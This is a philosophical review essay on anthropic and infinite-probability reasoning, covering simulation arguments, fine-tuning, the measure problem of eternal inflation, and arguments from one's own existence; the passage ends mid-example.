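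His last objection is that if powerful agents control your world, they could have invented your memories, including everything you think you know about computers and what civilisations want. You would then lose your reasons for believing that there are many simulations. Chalmers replies that a simulation wouldn't make most of your beliefs false. Tables and photons would still exist, but they would be made of digital processes. He also argues that convincing false memories are hard to produce. To give someone in a simulated New York detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco, the simulators would need a detailed model of San Francisco, so a small deceptive simulation tends to grow into a large one that deceives people less. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts that you could trust your memories in a simulation, but asks what reason you would have to trust them if hidden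 agents with unknown motives controlled them.

### The chance that simulations are conscious

Chalmers argues that even a sceptic should take seriously the possibility that we are simulated. If there is a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10% chance that unsimulated people will create many of them, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10% but thinks the second figure should be well below 1%, which would bring the combined chance below 0.1%.

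These calculations treat your own existence as neutral evidence. Suppose that there are 10,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and that either all of them are conscious or none are. The probability that you are simulated depends on the chance that they are conscious, but also on whether you accept SIA:

| Chance that simulated people are conscious | You are simulated, under SSA | You are simulated, under SSA and SIA together |
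|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.98% |
| 100% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The results are the same if the first column is the chance that conscious simulated people are possible and exist in these numbers. Under SSA, with only conscious beings in the reference class, Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith are right to concentrate on that chance, because it almost entirely determines the answer. If you add SIA, you might be more likely simulated than not even on Godfrey-Smith's low figures. The chance would have to fall below 1 in 10,000 before you were more likely to be unsimulated.

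You would get the figures in the last column without SIA if your reference class included simulated people even if they weren't conscious. If simulated people aren't conscious, a random member of that class has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being conscious, so the fact that you are conscious would be strong evidence that simulated people are too. You could become almost certain that computers can be conscious just by learning that engineers had built a large number of simulations. This is as hard to accept as the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, which is a good reason to leave unconscious systems out of the class.

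In *Zombies in the Basement?*, Barta (2024) concludes that being conscious is no evidence about whether you are simulated. If simulated people can't be conscious, then you aren't one of them, but consciousness might be possible only inside simulations, in which case you must be in one. Barta considers both views weak but plausible. No experiment could refute the second, since simulated neuroscientists would find the same links between brains and experience as real ones. But, as Norton would object, this doesn't make the two views equally probable.

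The result also depends on what a figure such as 10% means. In the table, it is the chance that all simulated people are conscious rather than none. But perhaps only some ways of building a simulation produce experience, as Godfrey-Smith's view that substrate independence comes in degrees might suggest. If exactly one simulated person in ten is conscious, there are 1,000 conscious simulated people for every unsimulated one. The probability that you are simulated is then 99.9% rather than 10%, even without SIA.

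## What if the possibilities are infinite?

The simulation argument involved finite numbers of people, such as 10,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. But many cosmologists think the universe contains infinitely many observers, and perhaps a constant of nature could have had any of infinitely many values. We may want to treat these possibilities as equally likely, as we did with duplicates in a finite world, but the usual rules of probability don't allow it.

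### A lottery with a ticket for every number

Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every ticket has the same probability *p* of winning. If *p* were above zero, however small, the probabilities of enough tickets would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So *p* must be zero. Mathematicians normally require probabilities to be countably additive, which means that even for an endless list of rival events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that some ticket wins is then 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0, although one ticket is certain to win.

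A measure is normalizable if its total weight is finite, because we can then scale it so that the total is 1. Some measures on infinite sets are normalizable. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, and a dart can be equally likely to land anywhere on a line one metre long, although the line contains infinitely many points. But a measure can't be normalized if it gives equal weight to every ticket in an endless list, or to equal lengths of an endless line.

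Using proportions instead doesn't settle the probabilities, because a proportion can depend on the order in which we list the numbers. In the usual order, the proportion of even numbers approaches 1/2, which suggests giving an even winner a probability of 1/2. *Eternal inflation* (Norton, 2018) repeats an argument from the physicist Alan Guth that uses the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. This list also contains every number exactly once, but the proportion of even numbers in it approaches 1/3. Other orders could make the proportion approach any fraction we like.

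### The fine-tuning argument

Physicists have calculated that life would be impossible if some constants of nature were slightly different. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, 2005) gives the example of the ratio between the masses of the electron and the proton. A change of more than a few percent would make elements as complex as carbon unstable. Some people infer that there are many universes with different constants, and others infer that somebody designed ours.

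Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe’s Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, states the argument as a claim about likelihoods:

P(fine-tuning | not chance) ≫ P(fine-tuning | chance)

"Chance" is the hypothesis that the constants fell by luck within the narrow range that permits life. Its rivals include many universes, a designer and undiscovered laws. The argument requires only that the second likelihood be far smaller than the first, so exact figures aren't necessary.

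McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, object that the probability of getting a life-permitting constant by chance may not exist. Suppose a constant could have been any positive number and we have no reason to favour one value over another. If we give equal weight to equal lengths of the number line, the total weight is infinite and can't be scaled to 1, so we can't calculate the probability of landing in the range that permits life. If we ignore this and divide the length of that range by the length of the whole line, we get zero, as we would for any other finite range.

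Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, gives an example. Suppose life requires a constant to be between 1.000 and 1.001. Finding it in that range seems like remarkable luck. If the required range were 0.001 to 10 million, few people would be impressed, although that range also has a probability of zero. McGrew and colleagues conclude that the argument from the narrow range is no better than the absurd argument from the wide one. Colyvan and colleagues add that if fine-tuning has a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem leaves the probability of any hypothesis given fine-tuning undefined.

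### Pruss accepts the absurd argument

Pruss agrees that the two arguments are equally good, but thinks both are sound. In an earlier version of the paper, *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2003), he imagines that a bomb will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no bias towards any place. You can take a bet that wins you $1 if it doesn't explode within a thousand miles of Earth and loses you $100 if it does. Before you decide, someone will tell you whether the explosion will be within 10^100 miles of Earth. If it will, the chance that it will be within a thousand miles is minuscule, so you should take the bet. If it won't, you are sure to win. You should take the bet either way, so you might as well take it without being told. The same reasoning works at any finite odds, so your confidence that the bomb will explode near Earth should be lower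 than any positive probability.

Pruss therefore gives up countable additivity and requires only that probabilities add up for finite lists of events. Every finite range can then have a probability of zero while the whole line has a probability of 1. He argues that we have no good reason to require more. The dart is certain to hit some point on the metre-long line, yet its probability of hitting any particular point is zero. So we already accept that we can't add up probabilities over an infinity too large to list, and he sees no reason to trust our intuitions more for endless lists. Finite additivity has a better defence, because someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

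However, we can't always rely on the reasoning about the bomb once we give up countable additivity. Suppose two envelopes each contain a number from the infinite lottery, drawn independently. You open the first and find 7 million. Only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to 7 million, so the second envelope is certain to contain a larger one. You would conclude the same whatever number you found, so it seems you should be certain before opening either envelope that the second number is larger. But if you start with the second envelope instead, the same argument makes you certain that the first number is larger. This reasoning was safe in the bomb example because you could hear only two answers, but it leads to a contradiction here because there are infinitely many.

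Pruss also admits that he can't solve a problem about how we describe the constant. Physicists could rewrite any law that contains a constant *K* using *C* = e^(−*K*). When *K* is any positive number, *C* is between 0 and 1, and a uniform distribution over *C* is normalizable. The narrow range for *K* then has a probability of about 0.04% and the wide one about 99.9%. The argument from the wide range therefore works with *K* but not with *C*, although both describe the same law. Pruss suggests that we prefer whichever gives the simpler law, but he doesn't find this very satisfactory.

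### Barnes limits the range

The physicist Luke Barnes replies that the problem isn't specific to fine-tuning. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, points out that many physical theories contain free parameters, numbers that the theory doesn't determine. To find how probable a theory makes any data, we have to average over the values of those parameters:

P(data | theory) = ∫ P(data | α, theory) × P(α | theory) dα

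Here α is the parameter, and the integral is a sum over all its possible values. If P(α | theory) isn't normalizable, we can't calculate how well the theory predicts anything. For example, suppose a theory allows a constant to be any positive number, with equal weights. Any measurement would then land in a range with zero probability on that theory. Barnes concludes that a theory with this problem isn't testable, so physicists must already have ways of avoiding it.

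He describes two kinds of constants. Some are measured in units of mass or energy and have an upper limit at the Planck scale. A single particle with the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^−8 kilograms, would be its own black hole according to a simple combination of quantum mechanics and general relativity. Nobody expects this to happen, but it shows that we can't trust our theories beyond that point. Other constants are pure numbers with no units. They may have an infinite range, but physicists expect them to be fairly close to 1, and so have no reason to spread the probability evenly over that range.

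Barnes uses these limits to calculate some likelihoods. The energy density of empty space must be between roughly −10^−90 and 10^−110 of the Planck density. Below that range, the universe would collapse within a second, and above it, no structures would form. A uniform distribution up to the Planck density gives a probability of about 10^−90. A similar calculation for a constant that affects the masses of particles gives about 10^−33.

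Colyvan and colleagues anticipated a reply of this kind. If we count only values consistent with the constants we have measured, the actual value is the only one left, so its probability is 1. If we count every logically possible value, every finite range has a probability of zero. We would have to pick a range in between, and they remark that the choice itself "needs to be fine tuned". They also object that even with a limited range, we would need a reason to distribute the probability evenly within it.

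Barnes answers the first objection by saying that a constant exists only as part of a theory, so it can't have a value at which the theory stops making sense. This is a good reason to use the Planck scale when testing our present theories, but it doesn't show what a better theory would allow, and the proposal that undiscovered laws explain fine-tuning is about a better theory. He answers the second objection by saying that we need some distribution to test any theory, and that a uniform one fairly represents our ignorance. But the choice of distribution matters greatly. Suppose we consider only positive energy densities and treat every tenfold range from 10^−130 of the Planck density up to the Planck density as equally likely. The probability that the density is below 10^−110 of the Planck density is then 20/130, or about 15%. Barnes would answer that quantum effects contribute energies near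 the Planck density, so small values ought to be surprising. The choice of distribution needs this kind of argument from physics, which ignorance alone can't provide.

### Distributions that are not uniform

Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, keep the infinite range but don't treat all values as equally likely. They use the principle of maximum entropy (entropy here measures uncertainty), which selects the distribution that adds the least information to what you already know. If you know only that a number lies in a finite range, this gives a uniform distribution. For a positive number with a known average, it gives an exponential distribution, in which larger numbers are less likely.

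Nobody knows the average for a constant of nature, since we can observe only one universe. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the range that permits life for every possible average and use the largest result as an upper limit on the probability of life. If the range extends a small fraction ε of its midpoint to either side, the upper limit is about 0.74ε. They take ε to be 10^−60 for one ratio involving the strength of gravity, which makes life extremely improbable. For the size of the ripples in the early universe that grew into galaxies, they use a range from 10^−6 to 10^−5 and get an upper limit of about 70%, so they conclude that this constant isn't finely tuned.

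We can apply each reply to Pruss's two ranges. The limit of a billion in the third row is only an illustration.

| Assumption about the constant | Probability of 1.000 to 1.001 | Probability of 0.001 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive number, equal weights, countable additivity | None exists | None exists |
| Any positive number, equal weights, finite additivity | 0 | 0 |
| Any number up to a billion, equal weights | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 |
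| Any positive number, exponential distribution | At most 0.04% | At most almost 100% |

The last two rows match the common judgement that only the narrow range is surprising. But the exponential distribution with an average of 1 is the one we get by treating every value of Pruss's *C* as equally likely. So Díaz-Pachón and colleagues still have to choose which variable to use, because taking the maximum over all the averages only removes the effect of the choice of units.

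Their results also depend on which numbers they allow. If gravity could have been repulsive, the constant could have been negative, and maximum entropy gives a bell curve with an unknown average and spread. A bell curve can be concentrated as tightly as we like on the range that permits life, so the upper limit rises to 1. They can lower it to about 0.48ε by requiring the average to be zero, so that neither sign is favoured. They defend allowing negative values by arguing that constants are more fundamental than theories, so only mathematics should limit constants in advance. Barnes disagrees, holding that a constant has no meaning outside its theory.

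Fumagalli thinks the argument survives because many plausible choices make life improbable, and because similar doubts affect widely accepted work in cosmology and statistical physics. That seems right when a theory comes with reasons for its limits and distribution. Knowing only that the life-permitting range is narrow is not enough to show that life is improbable.

### Eternal inflation

Whether the constants have an infinite range is debatable, but the theory of eternal inflation implies that infinitely many things actually exist. Inflation is a period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. Most cosmologists accept it because it explains why the universe looks so uniform and how galaxies began to form. In many versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere. Some regions stop inflating and become pocket universes, which may have different constants, while the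 space between them keeps expanding and produces more pocket universes.

As Guth puts it, anything that can happen will happen infinitely often. There are infinitely many pocket universes like ours and infinitely many unlike it, so we can't calculate what fraction are like ours without choosing an order to count them in. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. *The CMB and the measure of the multiverse* (2012) says that a measure "in effect constructs the probability space". SSA doesn't help, because a random draw from an infinite class has the same problem. FNC can't compare theories of infinite universes either.

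We can still make some predictions when the possibilities are infinite. Norton compares the pocket universes to an array of tossed coins, one of which is ours. If there are infinitely many coins, the fraction that landed heads depends on the order in which we count them. But if we know that each coin had a 1/2 chance of landing heads, then so did ours, however many others there are. Cosmologists can similarly follow the history of a single region and calculate what will probably happen to it. But the answer then depends on how that region started, which eternal inflation was supposed to make irrelevant.

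The alternative is to count everything up to some time, calculate the fractions, and let that time go to infinity. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, explains what happens if we use clock time. New pocket universes form faster and faster, so at any moment nearly all of them are young. Suppose, very conservatively, that the rate at which they form doubles every million years. There would be 2^700, or about 10^210, universes that are 13 billion years old for every one that is 13.7 billion years old. Ours is about 13.8 billion years old, which this measure makes extremely unlikely, so physicists rejected it. Other measures replace clock time with the amount that space has expanded, which avoids the problem. Choosing a measure because it gives the right answers is reasonable up to a point, but the predictions then can't count as much of a success for the theory.

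Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, attributes the difficulty to countable additivity, as Pruss does, but avoids it by assigning probabilities to the possible endless histories through the branching universe instead of to an endless list of places. There are as many of these histories as there are points on a line of length 1, so they can have a uniform distribution, as the dart does. But some sets of points cannot be assigned a length, so some questions about eternal inflation would have no answer.

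### Would the right measure be enough?

Guth and most cosmologists who work on inflation expect somebody to find the right measure. Smeenk argues that this would not be enough. With a measure, we could compare the sizes of different groups of pocket universes. To get a probability from this comparison, we would also have to assume that ours is a random choice from all the pocket universes.

Physicists make a similar assumption about a gas, but they can often justify it. As the molecules move, the gas passes through many of its possible states, and under suitable conditions it spends equal time in groups of states of equal size. The measure then corresponds to how long the gas spends in each group. A universe doesn't pass through all the possible universes like this. Smeenk illustrates the danger with two estimates of how likely inflation was to happen. Both use the same natural measure over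 possible universes, which isn't normalizable, so the physicists had to choose a time at which to compare the universes. Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam chose an early time and got a probability close to 1, while Gary Gibbons and Neil Turok chose a late time and got about 10^−80.

We could say instead that the random choice represents our ignorance about which observer we are. Smeenk answers that this brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. The case for equal probabilities was strongest for exact duplicates, and observers who measure different constants aren't duplicates. He also doubts that a successful prediction would prove much. Later versions of Weinberg's calculation give the measured cosmological constant a probability of 5% or 12%, depending on their other assumptions. Smeenk accepts that this is better than any rival explanation's result, but thinks it shows only that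 our observations are compatible with there being many universes.

### Olum's cards

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, asks whether any measure could meet two modest requirements. First, your probabilities shouldn't change if you learn nothing new and nobody dies or comes into existence in the meantime. Second, if two people who can't tell themselves apart meet, they should agree about anything they can both observe.

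He imagines a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. In each group, one person has a blue card in his pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. Each person's clock reads 12:00 when he is created, and the three can talk to one another. They all have the same probability of having the blue card, and exactly one of them has it, so that probability must be 1/3.

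The machine then rearranges everyone into pairs, each with one blue card and one red. This would be impossible with a finite number of people, because there are twice as many red cards as blue. With an infinite number, the machine can pair the two red cards from the first hour with the blue cards from the first and second hours, the two from the second hour with the blue cards from the third and fourth, and so on. Time passes more slowly for those who have to wait, so everyone meets his partner when his own clock reads 12:30. By the second requirement, each person should now give himself a probability of 1/2 of having the blue card. But everyone knew in advance that this would happen, so by the first requirement the probability should still be 1/3, and no measure can satisfy both requirements.

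If the universe ended after ten hours, there would be 10 blue cards and 20 red ones, and 10 people with red cards would never find a partner. Meeting a partner would then be evidence that you have a blue card, and raising the probability of that from 1/3 to 1/2 would be ordinary learning. Some physicists have proposed that time really ends at the point where we stop counting. Olum replies that this only replaces the infinite universe with a finite one, and he sees no reason to believe it just because it makes the calculations easier.

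Guth and Vanchurin accept that probabilities can change without new information. Olum objects with an example. You know that only one of your two doors is unlocked. At noon you are 99% sure it is the front door, but the measure you use to assign probabilities tells you that in ten seconds you will be 99% sure it is the back door. Nobody will touch the locks. A tiger appears one second after noon, and you need ten seconds to reach either door. You can run to the front door, which you will think is locked when you arrive, or to the back door, which you now think is locked. This seems a decisive objection to using such probabilities to guide action.

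Both requirements may be easier to satisfy in real cosmology than with the machine. Measures that first choose a pocket universe, and then an observer inside it, can satisfy them. But some of these measures predict a universe much smoother or lumpier than ours, and others predict that nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains. They also fail if pocket universes collide, as Olum expects they generally do. He concludes that we don't yet know how to reason about an infinite universe, not that the universe must be finite.

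### Norton's infinite lottery logic

Norton's solution is to stop assuming that uncertainty must take the form of probabilities. If we have no reason to favour any ticket in the infinite lottery, swapping the numbers on the tickets should make no difference. Two sets of tickets therefore have the same chance whenever some renumbering turns one into the other. This leaves three main kinds of outcome, apart from the certain and the impossible:

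| The winning ticket is one of | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | 1 to 1,000 | Unlikely |
| Infinitely many, with infinitely many left over | The even numbers | As likely as not |
| All but finitely many | Every number above 1,000 | Likely |

"As likely as not" doesn't mean a probability of 1/2. The multiples of four have the same chance as the even numbers, even though they seem to include only half of them. For an example from cosmology, suppose infinitely many pocket universes have a density within 10% of a certain value and infinitely many don't, and the same is true for 20%. Norton has to give both ranges the same chance, even though the wider range contains the narrower one.

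This logic still allows some predictions. A feature that only finitely many pocket universes have is less likely to be found in ours than a feature that infinitely many have. Suppose you draw from the lottery 1,000 times. It is unlikely that every number will be below a trillion, because only finitely many sequences of draws meet that condition. It is as likely as not that all 1,000 numbers will be the same, because that can happen in infinitely many ways. You can't predict how many of them will be even, since every total from 0 to 1,000 has the same chance. So we couldn't work out ordinary probabilities by watching how often things happen. Norton accepts that, because of these results, we can't test eternal inflation by asking whether we should expect universes like ours.

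Norton's logic avoids Olum's contradiction, because having a blue card is as likely as not at both 12:00 and 12:30. But suppose the person with the clock is told which hour he was created in. He could then be only one of three people, and should surely give himself a probability of 1/3 of having the blue card. He knows he would say 1/3 whichever hour he was told, yet Norton's view doesn't allow him to say it beforehand. Pruss met the same difficulty with the two envelopes. Anyone who reasons about infinitely many equal possibilities seems to have to give up the rule that what holds in every case holds overall. Norton treats this logic as a consequence of the facts about the multiverse, whereas he intends his logic of neutral support, which a later section discusses, for ignorance more generally.

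### Comparisons and infinitesimals

Parker (2020), in *Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic*, thinks Norton gives up too much. Norton gives each set of tickets a chance of its own. Parker proposes to use only comparisons between sets, such as "the even numbers are more likely than the multiples of four". If we renumber the tickets, we have to renumber both sets together, so one set still contains the other and the comparison still holds. We can therefore treat all the tickets alike and also say that a set is more likely than any part of it.

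Sets that don't overlap are harder to compare. One renumbering swaps the odd numbers with the even ones, so neither set can be more likely than the other. Another swaps the odd numbers with the multiples of four, so the same is true of that pair. If the sets in both pairs were equally likely, the even numbers would be as likely as the multiples of four, which we have just denied. The sets in at least one pair must therefore have no comparison. Parker concludes that this logic works better than Norton's for lottery tickets but is no more useful for evaluating theories of many universes. Pocket universes like ours and pocket universes unlike ours are two infinite sets with no overlap, and we have no good way to compare them.

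Another approach allows infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Pruss rejects them because of an argument from Timothy McGrew. If each ticket has an infinitesimal probability *i*, the total is *i* + *i* + *i* + ..., but if we group the tickets in pairs, the total is 2*i* + 2*i* + 2*i* + .... The second sum appears to be twice the first, although both must equal 1.

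The philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers, with Vieri Benci and Leon Horsten, has proposed axioms that avoid this contradiction. They replace countable additivity with a rule that bases a set's probability on its share of larger and larger finite collections of tickets. Infinite sums then depend on how many terms they have. Grouping the tickets in pairs doubles each term but halves the number of terms, so the total is still 1. Every ticket has some chance of winning, and a set is always more probable than any part of it. Fumagalli points out that infinitesimal probabilities could also support the fine-tuning argument when a constant has no upper limit. If equal lengths get equal infinitesimal weights, both of Pruss's ranges have infinitesimal probabilities, but the wide one is 10 billion times as probable as the narrow one.

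These axioms don't treat all the tickets alike in Norton's sense. Some renumbering turns the even numbers into the multiples of four, yet the axioms make an even number more probable than a multiple of four, because the even numbers include all the multiples of four and others too. The axioms also leave open which finite collections to use. If we use the first 10 numbers, the first 100 and so on in the usual order, the probability of an even number is 1/2 or infinitely close to it. If we use Guth's order, it is infinitely close to 1/3. For whole numbers, 1/2 seems the natural answer because they have a usual order, but pocket universes don't have one.

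## Is it improbable that you exist, or that your experience fits the world?

The fine-tuning argument starts from numbers that physicists can measure. Similar arguments start from facts about consciousness, such as that you exist, that you are alive in this century, that pain makes you pull your hand away, or that you are a human rather than a fish. Each fact looks very unlikely on some common view of minds, so people conclude that the view is probably false. To call these facts unlikely, we need to know who else might have been born or what else a brain might have felt, and how much weight to give each alternative.

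### The hotel of sleepers

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff argues that every conscious experience is equally yours, a view he calls universalism. On the usual view, you are one particular person, and you would never have existed if a different sperm had reached the egg. Each conception involves about 200 million sperm, and the right one also had to reach the egg when each of your ancestors was conceived. The chance of this happening in three conceptions is 1 in 8 × 10^24, and in 37 it is less likely than correctly guessing 1,000 coin tosses.

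Under universalism, an experience is yours simply because it has a first-person character, as all experiences do. You seem to be only one person because the experiences of different people are cut off from one another. So your existence has a probability of almost zero on the usual view and 1 under universalism. Zuboff concludes that universalism is almost certainly true unless its prior probability was equally tiny.

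He supports this with a story about a hotel, told here with 1,000 guests, including you. Experimenters put all the guests to sleep in numbered rooms. In the hard game, they draw one number and wake only the guest in that room. In the easy game, they wake everyone. You wake up without knowing which game they played. Your probability of waking was 1/1,000 in the hard game and 1 in the easy game, so if the games were equally likely at first, the probability of the easy game is now 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Even a halfer about Sleeping Beauty can accept this, because you knew when you fell asleep that you might never wake.

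Your existence could be improbable even though it has already happened. If you spill a box of 1,000 coins and they all land heads, you should still suspect that they have two heads. But Zuboff's argument can't treat your existence as certain from the start. If it had a prior probability of 1, it would have probability 1 on every hypothesis you took seriously, and could not favour any of them. The argument therefore requires you to imagine a state of opinion in which you might not have existed. A hotel guest was in a similar state when she checked in, but someone who is never born is never in any state of opinion.

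To remove this difference, suppose there are no guests, only a machine that creates either one person or 1,000. This resembles the presumptuous philosopher's problem, so SIA favours the larger number and SSA doesn't. But even this version is too favourable to Zuboff, because its two hypotheses differ on how many people there are, while universalism and the usual view are the same on who is born and what each person feels. A closer comparison is a machine that picks one of 1,000 recipes for people at random and creates one person from it, whichever view is true. On the usual view, only one of the recipes could have produced you, whereas under universalism you would have been whoever the machine created.

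| What happens | SSA | SSA and SIA together | If you had a number before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters wake one sleeping guest or all 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A machine creates one person or 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A machine creates one person on either view | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

Each figure is the probability of the easy game, of 1,000 people, or of universalism, all of which start at 50%. SSA here uses a reference class of everyone who exists, including sleeping guests.

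In the last row, even SIA doesn't support Zuboff's argument, because the number of people with your experience is the same on both views. FNC doesn't support it either, because someone with your memories is equally likely to exist on both. The argument works only if one of the recipes was already yours before the machine made anyone.

A defender of Zuboff could argue that no order of a shuffled deck is surprising in itself, but that two shuffled decks matching would be astonishing. On this view, your existence is such a match, between the sperm that succeeded and the ones you needed. But a match requires two things that we can specify separately. In the hotel case, these are the guest's room number and the number the experimenters draw. In your case, we find out which sperm you needed only by looking at which ones succeeded, so we can't specify the two separately.

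Even if the usual view were as improbable as Zuboff thinks, universalism would not be the only alternative. You might hold that you would still have existed if a different sperm had reached the egg, but would have grown up with different looks and talents. That makes your existence less improbable without making everyone else's experiences yours.

### Alive in this century

Zuboff's argument starts from the fact that you exist at all, while *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality* (Huemer, 2019) starts from the fact that you exist now. If time had no beginning or end and you could live only once, the probability that your life would be taking place now would be zero. You are alive now, so Huemer concludes that either the past is finite or people can live more than once. Huemer thinks the second is plausible because, given unlimited time, every state of the world will recur, and a future person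 who resembled you closely enough would be you. A later blog post, *Disembodied Souls Are People Too*, adds that if your birth had any chance of happening, it would already have happened at some point in an infinite past, so if you could live only once, your life would already be over.

Huemer's argument for immortality assumes that your one life was equally likely to fall in any of infinitely many centuries, but equal probabilities over infinitely many centuries can't be normalized to add up to 1. Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects that the argument confuses an infinitesimal probability with zero. Unlimited time also doesn't guarantee that everything recurs. Two particles could drift apart forever, ever more slowly, and never return to an earlier state, even if the distance between them never exceeded some limit.

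These objections are correct, but they don't reach the main problem, because we can restate the argument without infinity. Suppose the universe lasts for a million centuries, and that someone exactly like you lives in 100 of them, scattered at random. On a restrictive theory of persons, only one of these 100 people is you. On a permissive theory, all of them are. The result then depends on how we describe your evidence:

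| Evidence | Restrictive theory | Permissive theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This particular person is alive in this century | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 in 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 for permissive |
| Someone exactly like this is alive in this century | 100 in 1,000,000 | 100 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| "I am alive now", whoever thinks it and whenever | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Huemer's argument depends on the first description. McCutcheon argues for the third in *Existence is not Evidence for Immortality* (2020). When you think "I am alive now", you may not know who or when you are. You know only what any of your duplicates would also know by thinking the same words. A thought that is true whenever anyone has it can't favour one theory of persons over another.

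McCutcheon supports this with an example about coins. Either 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, or only the first ten of them do. Someone then picks one of the tossed coins at random and tells you that it landed heads every time. The probability of this is 1/1,024 in both cases, so you have learned nothing about how many people took part. Suppose the coin is number 500, but you don't know that. It would be a mistake to treat your evidence as "coin 500 landed heads ten times", because that has a probability of zero if only ten people took part, and you could then rule out the smaller experiment without seeing the coin's number. It would also be a mistake to treat your evidence as "some coin landed heads ten times". That has a probability of about 62% with 1,000 coins and 1% with ten, so it would favour the larger experiment by 64 to 1.

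Huemer replies that your existence is clearly evidence for some things, such as that your parents were fertile. He sees no reason why it can't also be evidence against the restrictive theory. McCutcheon answers that "my parents were fertile" is a claim about your own position. Perhaps 95% of adults are fertile, but nearly everyone who exists has fertile parents, so nearly everyone who thinks "my parents were fertile" is right. Whether persons can live more than once is a general fact that doesn't vary from person to person, so existing people can't be more likely to be among those who can.

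He treats an example of John Leslie's in a similar way. Fifty marksmen fire at you and you survive, so you suspect that someone conspired to save you. Your suspicion depends on knowing that fifty marksmen fired at you, as well as that you exist. If you had fainted before the shots and woken with amnesia, you would still know that you existed, but you would have no reason to suspect a conspiracy.

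McCutcheon therefore applies selection effects to events but not to general theories. He makes an exception for a theory on which there would certainly be no observers, since any observation refutes it. This distinction conflicts with SIA. Suppose you are the only conscious being, and a machine prints a long string of letters. It wakes you whenever it prints a C, shows you the next letter, and then erases your memory of it. On theory A, one letter in 1,000 is a C, and an E follows a third of the time. On theory B, one letter in a million is a C, and an E follows two thirds of the time. You wake and see an E. McCutcheon says this favours B by 2 to 1, because your unconscious moments don't count. SIA would favour A by 500 to 1, because you would have far more moments of seeing an E on A.

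But someone who accepts SIA can reject Huemer's argument without accepting McCutcheon's distinction. In the example with a million centuries, both theories predict 100 people with your experience and differ only on whether to call them one person. Zuboff's argument had the same problem. SIA does favour reincarnation when reincarnation adds lives. If a coin toss gives someone either one life or 1,000 successive lives with no memory of the earlier ones, a thirder who finds herself alive will be 99.9% sure that she has 1,000. Her being alive is evidence about how many lives there are, not about whether duplicates in different centuries are the same person.

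### Why pain goes with avoidance

Some arguments from consciousness do compare hypotheses on which people have different experiences. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, point out that our experiences fit our behaviour remarkably well. When you touch a hot stove, the damage puts your brain into a state that makes you pull your hand away. That state also comes with pain, which gives you a reason to do so. Conceivably, pain and pleasure could have been swapped, so that you avoided pleasant experiences and pursued painful ones.

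Evolution explains why we have a brain state that makes us avoid damage. It doesn't explain why that state feels bad, because natural selection can't change the laws that connect brain states to experiences. Cutter and Crummett begin by assuming dualism, the view that experiences are distinct from physical states and that laws of nature connect the two. They think that most conceivable laws would produce experiences that don't fit the physical states they accompany. The simplest laws, for example, might make every physical state produce the experience of the same buzzing noise. They conclude that harmony, the fit between experiences and physical states, is very improbable if nothing directs the universe towards valuable outcomes. It is much less improbable if God chose the laws, since harmony lets creatures act for good reasons.

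To illustrate, they suppose that harmony is 50 times as likely if theism is true as if atheism is. Someone who first thought atheism ten times as probable as theism should then think theism five times as probable as atheism. They admit that harmony might also support other views on which the universe favours value, such as belief in a creator who is not all-powerful.

They also discuss harmony between our experiences and what we say about them. We say that red looks more like orange than like green, and for us it does. Even if the brain causes both the report and the experience, we still need to explain why they match. Suppose a machine prints words and makes sounds. If it always makes a crunching sound before printing "HIGH", a common cause inside the machine explains the connection. If it makes a high sound before "HIGH", a loud one before "LOUD" and a rising one before "RISING", we also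 want to know why the sounds match what the words mean.

For the same reason, Cutter and Crummett doubt that it would help if experiences caused behaviour. If pain makes you pull your hand away, we can still ask why pain has that effect and pleasure doesn't.

A simpler response is that pain is bad only because we try to avoid it, so the match is no coincidence. Cutter and Crummett reply that a mind without a body could have exactly the same experience as someone being tortured, and that this experience would be bad even though it caused no behaviour. It is hard to deny that such a mind would be suffering, but less clear that its pain would give it a reason for any particular physical action.

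### A measure over the laws

The argument's probability space contains every conceivable set of laws connecting physical states to experiences. Nobody knows how much weight each set should have, and there may be infinitely many of them. McGrew and colleagues raised this objection to fine-tuning arguments, but it is stronger here. Physicists testing a constant for fine-tuning at least have a theory that contains it and some idea of its natural size, while we have no accepted theory of how brains produce experiences.

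A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a brain has three states, which make it avoid, seek or ignore something. The harmonious law pairs them with pain, pleasure and a neutral feeling. Suppose also that harmony has a 50% probability if someone designed the laws, and that the prior odds of design are 1 to 10.

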